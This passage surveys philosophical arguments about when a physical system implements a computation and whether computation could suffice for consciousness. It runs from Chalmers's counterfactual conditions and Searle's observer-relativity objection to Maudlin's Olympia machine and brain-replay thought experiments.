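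A computer that keeps each neuron's record in separate memory cells can meet the requirement much more easily than a rock, because changing one record affects the others.

Chalmers admits two defects in his definition. One is that it still counts the enormous, growing system as running the automaton. No such system could exist in practice, but Chalmers thinks a correct definition should still exclude it because it has the wrong causal structure. He suggests requiring a uniform physical mechanism behind each rule, or requiring that the relevant states make a causal difference, but he doesn't work out either idea. Someone could instead accept that such a large system does run every computation, just as an infinite library contains every book.

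The other defect is that the definition may exclude ordinary computers. Many operating systems use virtual memory, which moves data to wherever there is space and tracks it with pointers, so the record for neuron 5 may have no fixed location. Chalmers suggests relaxing the requirement, or saying that the computer runs a more complex automaton that includes the pointers and is mathematically related to the simpler one. Either change would need limits, because with too much freedom to define the parts, a rock would again count as running every program.

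Sprevak doubts that combinatorial-state automata can cover every kind of computation. A Turing machine, for example, has a head that follows rules and a tape that holds data. To get from square 1 to square 15,000, the head has to pass every square in between. In Chalmers's translation, the head and the squares are all components in one long list, and nothing requires a physical system to treat them differently. Adding such requirements for each type of computer would make the definition longer and less general. This is less of a problem for a simulation based on neurons, which are a natural choice of components, than for functionalists who think the mind depends on some other kind of computation.

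### Restrictions on which states count

Peter Godfrey-Smith reviewed this debate and added his own argument in *Triviality Arguments Against Functionalism* (2009). In *Online Papers*, he describes the challenge as the claim that a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or is no more informative than a description of behaviour. He thinks functionalists can resist it, but only by giving up some of the independence from physical detail that they usually claim for functional descriptions.

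Godfrey-Smith and Chalmers disagree about how independent a system's parts must be. Many physical states of one region may count as the same component state, such as "neuron 5 is firing". Chalmers holds that each of these physical states must work properly with every physical state of the other regions. Godfrey-Smith considers this too strict, because living things change as they age. A person can keep the same functional organisation while ageing, even though a brain with one part in a state typical of childhood and the rest in states typical of old age might not work properly. If Godfrey-Smith is right, the conditions for running an automaton are weaker than Chalmers thinks, and more systems will meet them.

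Requiring the states in a group to resemble one another physically would strengthen the conditions and rule out Putnam's groups and the arbitrary lists in an input memory. But it might also rule out real computers, since the same bit may be stored as a charge in a memory chip and as a magnetised patch on a disk. Chalmers suggests requiring a uniform mechanism, but this faces a similar difficulty. He needs a standard for which mechanisms are uniform, yet he doubts that any objective standard separates natural states from unnatural ones.

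Another approach is to ask what a system is for. Piccinini distinguishes functionalism from computationalism in *The Mind as Neural Software?*. On his mechanistic account of computation, a system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to process certain physical states according to a rule. The rule must be medium-independent, meaning that it depends on differences between the states and not on what they are made of. The function must be teleological, meaning that it is what the mechanism is for, as a heart is for pumping blood. Shagrir discusses these requirements in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. A rock isn't for processing anything, so on this account it doesn't compute.

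The mechanistic account agrees well with ordinary judgments about which things are computers, but it is less suited to explaining consciousness if a machine's function comes from its designers or users. An exact physical duplicate of a computer running a brain simulation could come together by chance and have no users. On that view of functions, the duplicate would compute nothing, so a computational functionalist would have no reason to think it was conscious. The original computer's experience would then depend partly on its history or use. Basing functions on a machine's present physical organisation would avoid this, but the account would then need to specify which kinds of organisation are enough.

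A more radical response is to stop looking for a definition. *Computational Implementation* (2016) treats running a computation as a primitive concept, which philosophers can explain and illustrate but not define in simpler terms. It points out that most philosophically interesting concepts, including cause, person and knowledge, lack such a definition. That is a fair reason not to expect one here, and engineers manage well without one. But Sprevak thinks that if computation is to explain the mind, we need an account of how physical facts make it true that a system computes. Otherwise, running a computation would be a basic feature of the world alongside the particles and forces of physics. A primitive concept also gives no guidance in disputed cases, such as the lookup table.

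Sprevak's 2018 review covers the triviality arguments of Ian Hinckfuss, Searle, Putnam and Chalmers. He concludes that they refute the simple mapping account, and that more sophisticated accounts can avoid triviality but always have some drawback. He tentatively suggests pluralism, the view that more than one account of what it is to run a computation is acceptable. A scientist can then choose the account that suits the work at hand, but a computational functionalist has less freedom, because whether a machine is in pain shouldn't depend on which account someone finds convenient.

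### Whether the decoding does the work

Scott Aaronson proposes a different test in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess. The laws of physics take each initial state of the waterfall to a different final state. Suppose they take s₁, s₂ and s₃ to t₁, t₂ and t₃. We want a program that turns 1 into 2, 2 into 3, and 3 into 1. If we label s₁, s₂ and s₃ as 1, 2 and 3, and t₁, t₂ and t₃ as 2, 3 and 1, the waterfall gives the right answers. For chess, we label each initial state with a position and the corresponding final state with a good move.

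Aaronson asks how someone would use the waterfall to play chess. They would need an efficient procedure for turning a chess position into an initial state of the waterfall, and another for reading a move from the final state. But the rules of chess don't affect the water, so these procedures would have to find the good moves. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. If he is right, the waterfall contributes nothing to the game, no matter who interprets it.

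Computer scientists face a similar difficulty when they compare how hard two problems are. They often use a reduction, a procedure that solves one problem with the help of a solver for the other. If the procedure can solve the first problem by itself, it can ignore the solver, and the reduction shows nothing. When comparing problems that a computer can solve reasonably quickly, they therefore often limit the procedure to a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. For a million-bit input, the logarithm is about 20, so the memory may be only a small multiple of 20 bits. Aaronson suggests the same rule for physical systems, so that anyone who claims a waterfall is equivalent to a chess program would have to translate between them by a method too weak to play chess.

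His test also shows what is wrong with the input memory. To find out whether the list 0110100 stands for Even or Odd, we have to count the 1s, which is the task the machine was supposed to perform. If the list stood for a state of a simulated brain, we would have to run the whole simulation ourselves to find out which state. In a real brain simulation, we need only a little arithmetic to get a particle's position from a byte, because the computer has already calculated how the particle moved.

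Aaronson acknowledges that every description of a computational problem assumes a way of writing its inputs and outputs. If people wrote numbers as lists of their prime factors, finding the factors would take no work. He replies that if an encoding already contains the solutions to chess problems, those solutions can't be credited to the waterfall alone. This reply is convincing for extreme cases, but it doesn't set an exact limit on how much computation a decoding may do.

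A further difficulty is that complexity theory describes how the work grows as problems get larger, whereas simulating one person's brain for one minute is a single problem of fixed size. Aaronson discusses the same point about chess. Playing perfectly on an ordinary board would take something like 10⁶⁰ steps, a fixed number, so strictly speaking the theory puts no limit on it. He answers that growth rates have usually been a good guide to fixed cases too.

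It is also unclear why the difficulty of decoding a system should affect what the system feels. Easy decoding helps an outside observer, but a brain is conscious even though nobody can decode it easily. The best answer is probably that the test shows where the computation takes place. If the person decoding the waterfall has to work out every chess move, the causal structure of a chess program is in that person, not in the water. On this reading, the test supports Chalmers's requirement for causal structure rather than replacing it.

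Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of digital minds, proposes giving more weight to simpler interpretations of a physical system instead of ruling some out. One way to make this precise is to give each interpretation a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the number of bits in its shortest description. An interpretation that takes ten more bits to describe than another then has about a thousandth of its weight.

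The description of Putnam's rock can contain the program for a brain simulation and the brain's starting state, with an instruction to label each moment by running the program up to that point, so it needn't list every label. If the starting state needs at least one bit for each of 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and those bits can't be compressed, the description is at least 1.8 × 10¹⁴ bits long. A real computer already holds the program and the starting state in its memory, so we only have to describe how it stores them. The rock's interpretation therefore has a weight roughly 2 to the power of 10¹⁴ times smaller than the computer's.

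This difference is so large that the rock's weight is negligible, though never zero. The proposal also needs an account of what the weight measures. It could be the probability that the system has an experience, how much experience it has, or how much the experience matters morally. And the length of a description depends on the language we use. Changing the language adds or removes at most a fixed number of bits, which makes no practical difference to the rock but may matter a great deal when both descriptions are short, as with the unsigned and two's complement readings of a byte.

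### Why more than one program may remain

A small example shows how much Chalmers's conditions rule out. Three on-off switches have eight possible combined positions. A rule table gives the next position for each of these eight, so there are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible tables. Suppose an engineer wires the switches to follow one of these tables, and each step of an automaton has to match one step of the switches.

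If the automaton has eight undivided states, we can label the switches' positions in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320 ways. If it has three components, and each must correspond to a different switch, we can assign the components to the switches in only six ways. We can also choose which position of each switch stands for 1, which gives eight combinations across the three switches. That makes 6 × 8 = 48 labelings, so the switches run at most 48 of the 16,777,216 tables.

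Forty-eight is a tiny share, but it is still more than one. *Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories* distinguishes two kinds of triviality that philosophers often confuse. One casts doubt on the difference between systems that compute and systems that don't, and the other on the difference between one computation and another. Chalmers's conditions are a good answer to the first, at least for systems that could physically exist. They make it very unlikely that a rock, or the wall that Searle said was running a word processor, runs a brain simulation. But they don't rule out that a computer running one brain simulation is running another at the same time.

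Chalmers accepts that a system can run several automata, but he doesn't think this makes computation subjective, because whether the system runs any particular automaton is still an objective fact. If a powerful computer ran two complex AI programs at once, he would expect it to have two minds. He therefore suggests that a mind belongs to a physical system together with an automaton, rather than to the system alone.

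This is compatible with supervenience if a physical state can determine a collection of experiences instead of a single one. The computer's hardware state would then fix every mind it supports, and each mind could have a definite experience. But anyone who claims that the computer is tasting coffee and nothing else also has to show that it isn't running any other automaton sufficient for a mind, and none of these restrictions shows that on its own.

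## Whether computation exists only for an observer

Chalmers's conditions explain why a rock doesn't run a brain simulation, but they don't answer an objection that Searle considered deeper. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he argued that nothing is a symbol because of its physics alone. A voltage counts as a 1 only because someone uses or interprets it that way. If he is right, physics alone doesn't make anything a computer, so running a program can't be what makes a system conscious.

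### Searle's wall

Searle illustrated the problem with the wall behind him. The wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements has the same formal structure as WordStar, an early word processor. He argued that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall is therefore running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running every program, including any program that the brain runs.

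The answer to Putnam's earlier, similar conclusion about rocks applies here too. A computer running WordStar would have shown a different letter if the user had pressed a different key, but nothing suggests that the wall's molecules would have moved in a corresponding way. Searle expected this kind of reply. As Preston explains, he thought a stricter definition of computation wouldn't help, because syntax (the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them, but not their meanings) is "essentially an observer-relative notion".

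It is possible to read the argument as depending on the wall. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument* starts from the claim that anything can be viewed as manipulating symbols, and derives from it that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. On that reading, showing that the wall doesn't run WordStar would answer Searle. Preston treats the point about syntax as a separate argument. Applied to consciousness, it goes as follows:

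1. To compute is to manipulate symbols according to rules.
2. Nothing is a symbol because of its physics alone. Someone has to treat it as one.
3. So nothing computes because of its physics alone.
4. Whether a system has experiences doesn't depend on how anyone else treats it.
5. So running a program can't be what gives a system experiences.

Searle's paper is about whether the brain is a digital computer, and it goes only as far as the third step. He set aside whether the mind is a program because he thought the Chinese room argument had already settled that. He explained in The New York Review of Books that the Chinese room showed that meaning is not intrinsic to syntax, and that his new point was that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. The fourth premise is hard to reject, since someone's toothache shouldn't depend on what another person takes it to be. Most of the dispute is about the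 second premise.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, develops the objection into an argument that computation could never produce experience. He works at Google DeepMind, though he presents the argument as his own and not his employer's. It has five steps:

1. The physical processes in brains and computers are continuous and contain no symbols.
2. Such a process counts as a computation only if an agent that has experiences divides it into a finite set of meaningful states.
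3. So computation presupposes experience.
4. If computation presupposes experience, it can't produce experience.
5. So running a program can't make anything conscious.

Lerchner calls the agent in the second premise a mapmaker. He says that to form the concept of red, a person has to see many red things and pick out what those experiences have in common. The person can then choose a token, such as a pattern of voltages, to stand for the concept, but the token has no connection with redness apart from that choice. A program may group pictures by colour without being told what the colours are. Lerchner thinks its group of red pictures is only a region in a mathematical space unless anchored in an experience of red.

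He concludes that physics gives rise to consciousness, and that conscious beings form concepts and then invent computations to keep track of those concepts. He thinks functionalists have the order wrong because they hold that physics gives rise to computation, and computation to consciousness.

Lerchner allows that an artificial system, even a nonliving one, could have experiences if it had the right physical constitution, but its program would not be the reason. A computer running a brain simulation might therefore feel something, but we would have no reason to expect it to taste coffee when the simulated person does.

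### Two meanings of "observer-relative"

A room at 20 °C is also at 68 °F. The number depends on the scale someone chooses, but both descriptions are true, and the room would be warmer than the cellar even if nobody had invented a scale. By contrast, a jumper on the grass is a goalpost only because some children have agreed to treat it as one. Until they agree, there is no fact about whether a ball that rolls past it is a goal.

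Computation could be observer-relative in two ways. There may be many true descriptions of what a machine computes, from which people choose the one that suits them. Or there may be no fact about what it computes until someone chooses a description. Searle and Lerchner need the second, stronger claim, that a machine is a computer only because people treat it as one, just as posts are goalposts only because people treat them that way.

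Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Lerchner's conclusion with the example of a logic gate that behaves as follows:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V |

Suppose a logic gate outputs 5 V when both inputs are 5 V, and 0 V otherwise. If 5 V means true and 0 V means false, the gate computes AND. If the meanings are swapped, the same gate computes OR, because its output is true whenever at least one input is true. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that what a system computes always depends on the mapping an observer uses.

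But the observer has only limited freedom to choose which function the gate computes. We can decide separately for each of the three wires which voltage means true, which gives eight labellings. The gate computes a different function under each, so it can compute only eight of the 16 possible functions from two true-or-false inputs to one true-or-false output. Exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one input is true, is not among them. It gives each output in two of the four rows of its truth table, whereas this gate has one row whose output differs from the other three, however the wires are labelled. That three-to-one split is a fact about the gate even if nobody ever labels its wires. Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge in a footnote that more complex systems allow fewer consistent interpretations, though they maintain that the labels always play a part.

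Lerchner's own example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key someone uses to read it, the series could be a melody, the same melody backwards, or a list of share prices. Here too, the pattern limits which keys will work. Suppose the states a, b, a, c stand for the notes C, D, C, E. To read the melody backwards, as E, C, D, C, state a would have to stand for E the first time and D the second. A list of share prices would fit only if the first and third prices were the same. The voltages therefore fix that the first and third items match, though not whether the series is about music or money.

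Bishop and Nasuto similarly describe using a chess program to control a strip of coloured lights in an art installation. People decide whether the program is for playing chess or decorating a gallery, but they don't decide how one state of the machine leads to the next. All these examples support the weaker claim, that we can choose among many true descriptions. That is still a problem for anyone who thinks a machine's experience depends on what its states are about, but less of one for a functionalist who thinks only the pattern matters.

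### Voltage thresholds

Lerchner says that when a voltage in a computer rises from 2.0 to 2.1 volts, the physical state changes but the computation doesn't, because the mapmaker treats both voltages as the same symbol. He infers that the course of the computation depends on the mapmaker's rules and not on the physics.

However, circuits already group voltages this way. In one common family of logic chips, a gate responds one way to every input from 2 V to 5 V and another way to every input below 0.8 V. Raising the input from 2.0 to 2.1 V leaves the output the same because of how the transistors work, not because someone agreed to ignore the difference. Engineers chose the thresholds, but anyone can measure them, and an identical chip that formed by accident would have the same thresholds.

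The mechanistic account of computation builds on facts like these. As Dewhurst describes it, two digits are of the same type if each kind of processor handles them in the same way, so we can classify digits without saying what they represent.

Lerchner accepts that settling into stable voltages, which he calls discretization, is a physical process. But he thinks only a mapmaker can do what he calls alphabetization, which is assigning those voltages to a set of symbols such as 0 and 1. He is right if a symbol has to mean something to somebody. A functionalist can instead use "symbol" for any state with a certain causal role in the machine, and then discretization is enough. Functionalists could also give up the word "computation" and say that the right causal organisation is sufficient for consciousness, as Chalmers does in his principle of organisational invariance. Lerchner would need a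 different argument against that claim.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Canonical Functionalism*, propose a way to describe a machine's organisation without giving its states meanings. They count two states as the same if no possible series of future inputs would lead to different outputs. One of their examples is a machine with four states:

| State | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 | Output |
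|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | even |
| b | a | d | even |
| c | d | a | odd |
| d | c | b | odd |

As in the automaton that an input memory can imitate, only an input of 1 switches the machine between even and odd. Whatever inputs follow, the machine gives the same outputs whether it starts in a or b, and the same goes for c and d. So as far as its outputs are concerned, the machine has only two states, and nobody had to decide that a and b belong together. Kanai and Ma prove that if two machines give the same outputs for every possible series of inputs, they have the same structure once we merge the equivalent states in each.

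Some choice remains, because the result depends on what counts as an input or an output. Suppose a brain simulation runs on a computer with no keyboard or screen. If we count nothing as an output, no two states can lead to different outputs, so all the simulation's states merge into one. If we count the contents of every memory cell, no two memory states merge. Kanai and Ma say that specifying the inputs and outputs fixes the structure, but they don't show that physics determines what the inputs and outputs are. Their theorem also implies that an endless lookup table with the same outputs as a brain would have the same structure as the brain. They allow that a theory of consciousness may have to add more features to the structure.

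Bishop and Nasuto discuss a similar view of Kanai's, which he sums up as "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." They accept that voltages affect one another whether or not anyone is watching. But "the right causal organisation" is a type that many different machines could share, and they argue that someone has to decide which machines belong to it. The same objection applies to their own view that consciousness depends on metabolism or something equivalent. They allow that an artificial system might have it, so they also need a type that includes some physical processes and excludes others. If types always need an observer to define them, then their view also makes consciousness depend on an observer.

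### Machines that use their own states

A machine can also use its states without anyone reading them. A robot might store its battery level in a byte and drive to a charger when the number falls below 50. If a technician labels the byte "temperature" in the manual, the robot still recharges at the right times. The battery changes the byte, and the byte controls the recharging, so the technician's label seems to be a mistake rather than just another description.

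Lerchner replies that the robot's controller still only handles numbers, and that it gets them from a converter that people calibrated. He compares the robot to a weather model, which doesn't become the atmosphere when it receives live atmospheric data. But he accepts that sensors and motors can connect a machine's symbols to things in the world. This weakens his second premise, because it suggests that the robot's own connections can settle what the byte refers to. The calibration doesn't restore the premise, since natural selection calibrated the human eye without having any experiences. A functionalist can accept his remaining claim, that referring to something isn't the same as experiencing it.

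When a simulated brain controls a simulated body, all of the control happens inside the computer. The records of simulated neurons change the record of a hand, which changes the record of a cup, which changes the records of the eyes. It is less clear that this loop determines what the records refer to, because it includes no real hand or cup.

Bishop and Nasuto think that nothing is at stake for a robot itself, because engineers built it and gave it its goals. An animal has to keep itself alive, so hunger matters to it. This difference may be a reason to deny that the robot feels anything, but not that the byte records the battery level.

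### Whether computation could still produce experience

Lerchner's fourth premise doesn't hold in general, even if every computation needs a mapmaker. A child's brain exists only because of parents who have experiences, but it still produces the child's own experiences. Similarly, a computation might depend on a programmer's experience and still produce experience in someone else. The third step implies at most that the first experience in history didn't come from a computation.

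Lerchner could answer that a machine computes only while someone's interpretation applies to it, which brings his argument back to Searle's. On that view, if computation were enough for experience, a simulated person's toothache would depend on how a programmer interpreted the machine, and might stop if no one were left to interpret it. This would be a good reason to reject computational functionalism, but only if something is a computer, as something is a goalpost, because people treat it as one. The examples of the gate and the melody don't show this.

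Lerchner also makes an argument that doesn't depend on who labels the states. When a computer simulates pain, a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. The machine would do the same if its symbols meant nothing. But real pain has physical effects, such as making someone say "I am in pain", so Lerchner concludes that pain must be a physical process in its own right.

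But neurons also fire when their voltage crosses a threshold, and we don't infer from this that pain has no effects in a brain. If pain can be a physical process made up of many neurons firing, a functionalist can say that a simulated person's pain is one made up of many circuits switching. Lerchner needs a further reason to accept this kind of explanation for brains and reject it for computers.

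He also argues that if running an algorithm on a chip produced experience, the chip would have to be conscious because of its material alone, whatever algorithm it ran. But loading another program physically changes the chip by altering the charges in memory, and those charges affect which signals follow which. Findlay and colleagues found that changing the program hardly altered the cause-effect structure of their small computer, but that result bears on experience only if integrated information theory is right.

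### Bishop and Nasuto's metabolic account

Bishop and Nasuto trace most of Lerchner's ideas to earlier writers and add their own account of what a conscious system needs, called metabolic physicalism. They rely on what the biologist Robert Rosen called closure to efficient causation, meaning that a living system makes and maintains all of its own working parts. They cite proofs by Rosen and Aloisius Louie that a system has this closure completely or not at all, and that nobody could produce it by gradually adding parts to a machine. Like the other views that require a self-maintaining system, metabolic physicalism implies that a brain simulation on an ordinary computer is not conscious.

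Even if the proofs are correct, they only separate two classes of system and can't show that all conscious systems belong to one of them. Bishop and Nasuto also describe a robot controlled by a culture of living rat neurons. The robot showed no sign of understanding, which they attribute to the neurons' separation from a living body. But most theories would predict little understanding from neurons in a dish, so the experiment does little to support theirs.

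The metabolic account is also largely independent of the argument about observers. Even if there were a single objective fact about what a computer was computing, the computer would have no metabolism, so Bishop and Nasuto would still deny that it was conscious. And if computation were observer-relative, experience might still depend on some physical property other than metabolism.

Bishop and Nasuto also discuss an objection from Chrisley, who points out that a computer could be conscious even if computation alone isn't enough. A McLaren can't win a Grand Prix without a skilled driver and a good pit crew, but it can still be an essential part of a winning team. Computation might likewise be an essential part of one way of being conscious. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical processes alone would account for the consciousness, and that describing them as computation adds nothing. Their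 reply still allows a machine with suitable hardware to be conscious partly because of the physical activity that its program sets up.

### Computational explanations of the brain

If physical facts never determine what a system computes, neuroscientists have to reconsider what they mean when they say that the brain computes. Searle's paper was mainly about this problem, and he concluded that scientists could describe the brain as a digital computer but could never discover that it intrinsically was one.

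Kirchhoff takes a similar view in his book *The Idealized Mind* (2025). In *Author’s Reply to Corey Maley*, he accepts computational models as a legitimate way to study the brain but doubts that neural systems literally compute. In the book, he also accuses the philosopher Frances Egan of confusing the map with the territory, a charge he discusses in *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan*. Egan answers in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* that a model is true of a system if the system has the properties that the model attributes to it. One has to know which properties those are, just as a map reader has to know whether the colours show the height of the land, mark political boundaries, or only make the map easier to read.

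Neuroscientists say that cells in an owl's brain compute the difference between the times at which a sound reaches its two ears. Nerve fibres delay the signals from the ears by different amounts, and each cell fires most when signals from both ears reach it at the same moment. Which cell fires most therefore depends on where the sound came from. These delays and coincidences exist in the brain whether or not anyone calls the process a computation.

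Even if Searle is right that the word "compute" applies only relative to an observer, most of the explanation of a brain's behaviour still holds. A computer's behaviour has the same kind of explanation, in terms of stored charges and switching circuits. Someone who accepts such explanations as objective for brains has no reason to call them observer-relative for computers.

In *Against computational perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo rejects the view that computation depends on someone's perspective and prefers to ground it in what a mechanism is for. Evolution could give the owl's cells a function without any observer. Bishop and Nasuto accept that evolution narrows down the possible descriptions but argue that it doesn't select just one, because a mechanism with a single biological function may still fit either an AND or an OR description. This ambiguity makes no difference to explaining how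 an owl catches a mouse, since both descriptions predict the same firings. The ambiguity matters to consciousness only if two descriptions could fit the same mechanism equally well but imply different experiences.

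## Recordings, replays and data that nobody runs

Under Chalmers's counterfactual condition, a machine runs a program only if it would also have responded correctly to data it never receives. Computational functionalism then implies that two machines could go through the same physical changes for a minute and only one of them have a toothache, because the other would have responded incorrectly if its data had been different. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, designed an imaginary machine to show that functionalists are committed to this, and argued that they shouldn't accept it.

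### Olympia

Maudlin assumes that some program gives a toothache to any machine that runs it on certain data. He starts with Klara, a clockwork Turing machine that runs this program. Its head reads a tape one symbol at a time, and a table determines what the head writes, where it moves and which internal state the machine enters next. The tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0.

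Maudlin rearranges the troughs so that the head visits them from left to right during this run, and gives Klara a map of the new positions. If the program returns to an earlier trough, he adds a second trough and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together. These changes don't affect what Klara computes.

He then designs a second machine, Olympia, to make the same changes to the water with as little activity as possible. An arm travels along the row of troughs and, where one needs emptying, knocks a rod that opens the drain. A hose on the arm fills other troughs, except where a barrier turns the water away.

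A much simpler program shows how this works. Suppose Klara counts the full troughs it meets, and leaves each trough full if the count so far is odd and empty if it is even. For three troughs, the run might go as follows:

| | Trough 1 | Trough 2 | Trough 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water at the start | Full | Empty | Full |
| Klara's state on arrival | Even | Odd | Odd |
| What Olympia's arm does | Nothing | Fills it | Empties it |
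| Water at the end | Full | Full | Empty |

The arm gets the right result without reading anything. But if trough 2 had started full, Klara would have left the troughs full, empty and full, while the arm would still have left them full, full and empty. The arm is therefore not running Klara's program.

To supply the missing responses, Maudlin adds a copy of Klara at each trough. Each copy is in the state Klara would be in on arriving there, and a block of wood between its gears stops it from moving. At each trough, a latch also holds a float at the expected water level until the arm arrives and releases it. If the water is at that level, the float stays still. Otherwise the float moves and pulls a chain that removes the block, the arm stops, and that copy of Klara takes over. In the example, if trough 2 were full, its float would free a copy in the state Odd, which would finish the count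 correctly. One further copy takes over if the arm reaches the end.

Maudlin counts Olympia as being in a given state of the program if a free copy of Klara is in that state, or if the arm is passing the trough where Klara would have been in it. By this definition, Olympia responds correctly to any data, so it runs the program. But when the troughs hold the expected data, the arm carries out the whole run while the copies of Klara stay still and the chains hang slack.

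### The same activity and the same experience

Applied to the toothache program, Maudlin's argument runs as follows:

1. Any machine that runs the program on the right data has a toothache while it does so.
2. A machine has a toothache only if it is running some nontrivial computation.
3. If two systems go through the same physical activity over a period, they have the same experiences during it.
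4. Olympia runs the program when the chains are attached, but performs no nontrivial computation when they are not.
5. With the expected data, Olympia's physical activity is the same whether or not the chains are attached.

It follows that Olympia has a toothache only when the chains are attached, and also that its experience is the same with or without them. At least one of the first three premises must therefore be false.

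Computational functionalism requires only the first premise. A functionalist could drop the second and say that the arm has a toothache even without the chains. But then a fixed series of movements would be enough for a toothache, and the program's rules would seem irrelevant to it. So the dispute is mostly about the third premise.

Maudlin's premise is stronger than the claim that experience supervenes on physical states. Olympia's physical state includes its chains, so experience could supervene on physical states and still differ with and without the chains. His premise rules this out because it makes experience depend only on what is happening at the time. He points out that stimulating particular areas of the brain produces pains and visual experiences at the time of the stimulation. This shows that activity matters, but it doesn't rule out that idle connections matter too.

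His better support comes from very small changes to Olympia. Suppose someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy of Klara, so that it doesn't touch them. The copies would now jam if a chain freed them, so Olympia no longer runs the program. Or suppose the chains slowly rust until they would snap if a float pulled them. On the functionalist's view, the toothache stops in either case, although every part moves as it did before. On this view, the same could happen in a brain. If someone cuts a synapse that plays no part in a pattern of firing, the person may be conscious during that pattern before the cut but not after it.

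Maudlin uses a pinball machine to answer the possible reply that a difference in what would have happened is itself a difference in physical activity. Removing pins that the ball never touches changes where other shots would have gone, but not what happens to this ball.

Maudlin allows that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious, if its parts affected one another as neurons do. Olympia's arm lacks this structure because it does the same thing at each trough, whatever the water level. He concludes that running a program isn't enough for a mind, and that the physical activity itself has to support the program's structure.

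Chalmers suggests that each rule needs a uniform physical mechanism. This would exclude Olympia, because an arm carries out the rules for the expected data and clockwork carries them out for all other data. But the requirement doesn't help with the cut synapse, because a brain uses the same mechanism when its input changes.

### Dispositions

Hardcastle replies in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin confuses an algorithm, which covers every possible input, with an actual computation, which takes one particular input to an output. If experience depends on the actual computation, it may not matter that the machine would have mishandled some other input.

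Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, bases his reply on dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as a glass's tendency to break when dropped. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, because its fragility depends on the glass and not on the foam. On Klein's theory, computing similarly depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it. Extra machinery isn't required, so a system can run a program on some inputs even if it couldn't run it on others.

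This deals well with the cut synapse, because the neurons that fire still have the dispositions they exercise. It also lets a functionalist deny that Olympia runs the program on the expected data, because the arm has no disposition to respond to the water and the copies of Klara do nothing. Olympia then has no toothache with or without its chains, and the contradiction disappears. But the functionalist has to say which dispositions a single run requires. If the requirement is too weak, a mechanism built for only one input, such as the arm, will meet it.

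A functionalist can instead keep the full counterfactual condition and reject Maudlin's third premise. The chains and motionless copies are physical parts that give Olympia its dispositions, and an experience might depend on them. Defenders of integrated information theory already think that a neuron can contribute to an experience without firing. This position is consistent, but a functionalist who takes it must accept that an experience such as a toothache could end because an unused chain had rusted.

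### Deleting unused branches

Bishop turns Chalmers's fading argument against the counterfactual condition. He imagines a robot that looks at a red square and, by assumption, has a bright experience of red. Its engineers know every input it will receive, so they delete the program's branches that this run won't use, one at a time. Each deletion produces the next robot in a series. If there are 1,000 unused branches, 1,000 deletions turn the program into a fixed list of steps. Every robot in the series goes through the same states and reports a red square.

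If the counterfactual condition matters to experience, the robots' experience of red must fade or vanish somewhere in the series. But neighbouring robots differ only in instructions that neither carries out. Bishop thinks it implausible that such instructions could affect what a robot experiences, so he concludes that the last robot sees red as the first one does. He then uses Putnam's method of labelling to match the last robot's states to those of any open physical system, and concludes that if the first robot is conscious, every such system is too.

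According to Bishop, Chalmers answered that the first robot is sensitive to its input while the last "merely acts like a clockwork toy". In Chalmers's own series, every system functions the same way. Joe, who has partly artificial neurons, would describe a blue uniform correctly, but a robot partway through the deletions might call a blue square red. Its judgments are therefore less reliable than Joe's, and a mistake about its own experience would be less surprising. Still, the two differ only in how they would behave in situations that don't arise, and Bishop denies that this could matter.

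Bishop adds another case, in which the first robot's camera link breaks and its image memory always contains a red square. The robot can no longer respond to what is in front of it, but its program receives the usual numbers, so Bishop expects its experience to stay the same. The case doesn't answer Chalmers, because the program would still respond differently if the image memory contained a blue square, whereas a program with its branches deleted would not.

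The move from the last robot to every physical system is also open to doubt. The shortened program still runs on a working processor, where each step causes the next. Someone could agree that unused branches don't matter and still deny that a rock sees red, because the rock's states match the program only once someone has labelled them.

### Replaying a brain

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagine a participant who sees a green light and presses a button to report it. Meanwhile, scientists record every action potential in the participant's brain, the electrical pulse a neuron produces when it fires. Nobody can do this yet. The largest electrode array the paper mentions had 65,536 channels, less than one for every million neurons in a human brain.

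The scientists then use electrodes to force every neuron to repeat its recorded voltages, whatever signals it receives. Originally, neuron A fired and made neuron B fire a moment later. In the replay, both fire with the same timing, but the electrodes make each one fire. The participant presses the button again because the replay also drives the neurons that control her hand.

If she still sees green, the scientists can next use light to block every synapse, which doesn't change the firing because the controller already determines it. Then surgeons remove the visual cortex, keep it alive, and replay the recording there too. They can repeat the surgery until single neurons lie scattered over any distance. Someone who thinks firing is enough for experience has no obvious reason to say she stops seeing green at any particular point. But if she doesn't see green even in the first replay, the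 same firing in the same brain can occur with or without an experience.

Gidon and colleagues think that several theories of consciousness would have to count the scattered neurons as conscious, unless their supporters add a further requirement. One is the theory that consciousness depends on feedback between areas of the cortex, since a replay can reproduce all the firing that the feedback caused. Integrated information theory implies that the participant loses consciousness in the first replay, because the neurons can no longer affect one another. Theories that locate consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field imply that her experience might not change until surgeons move the tissue.

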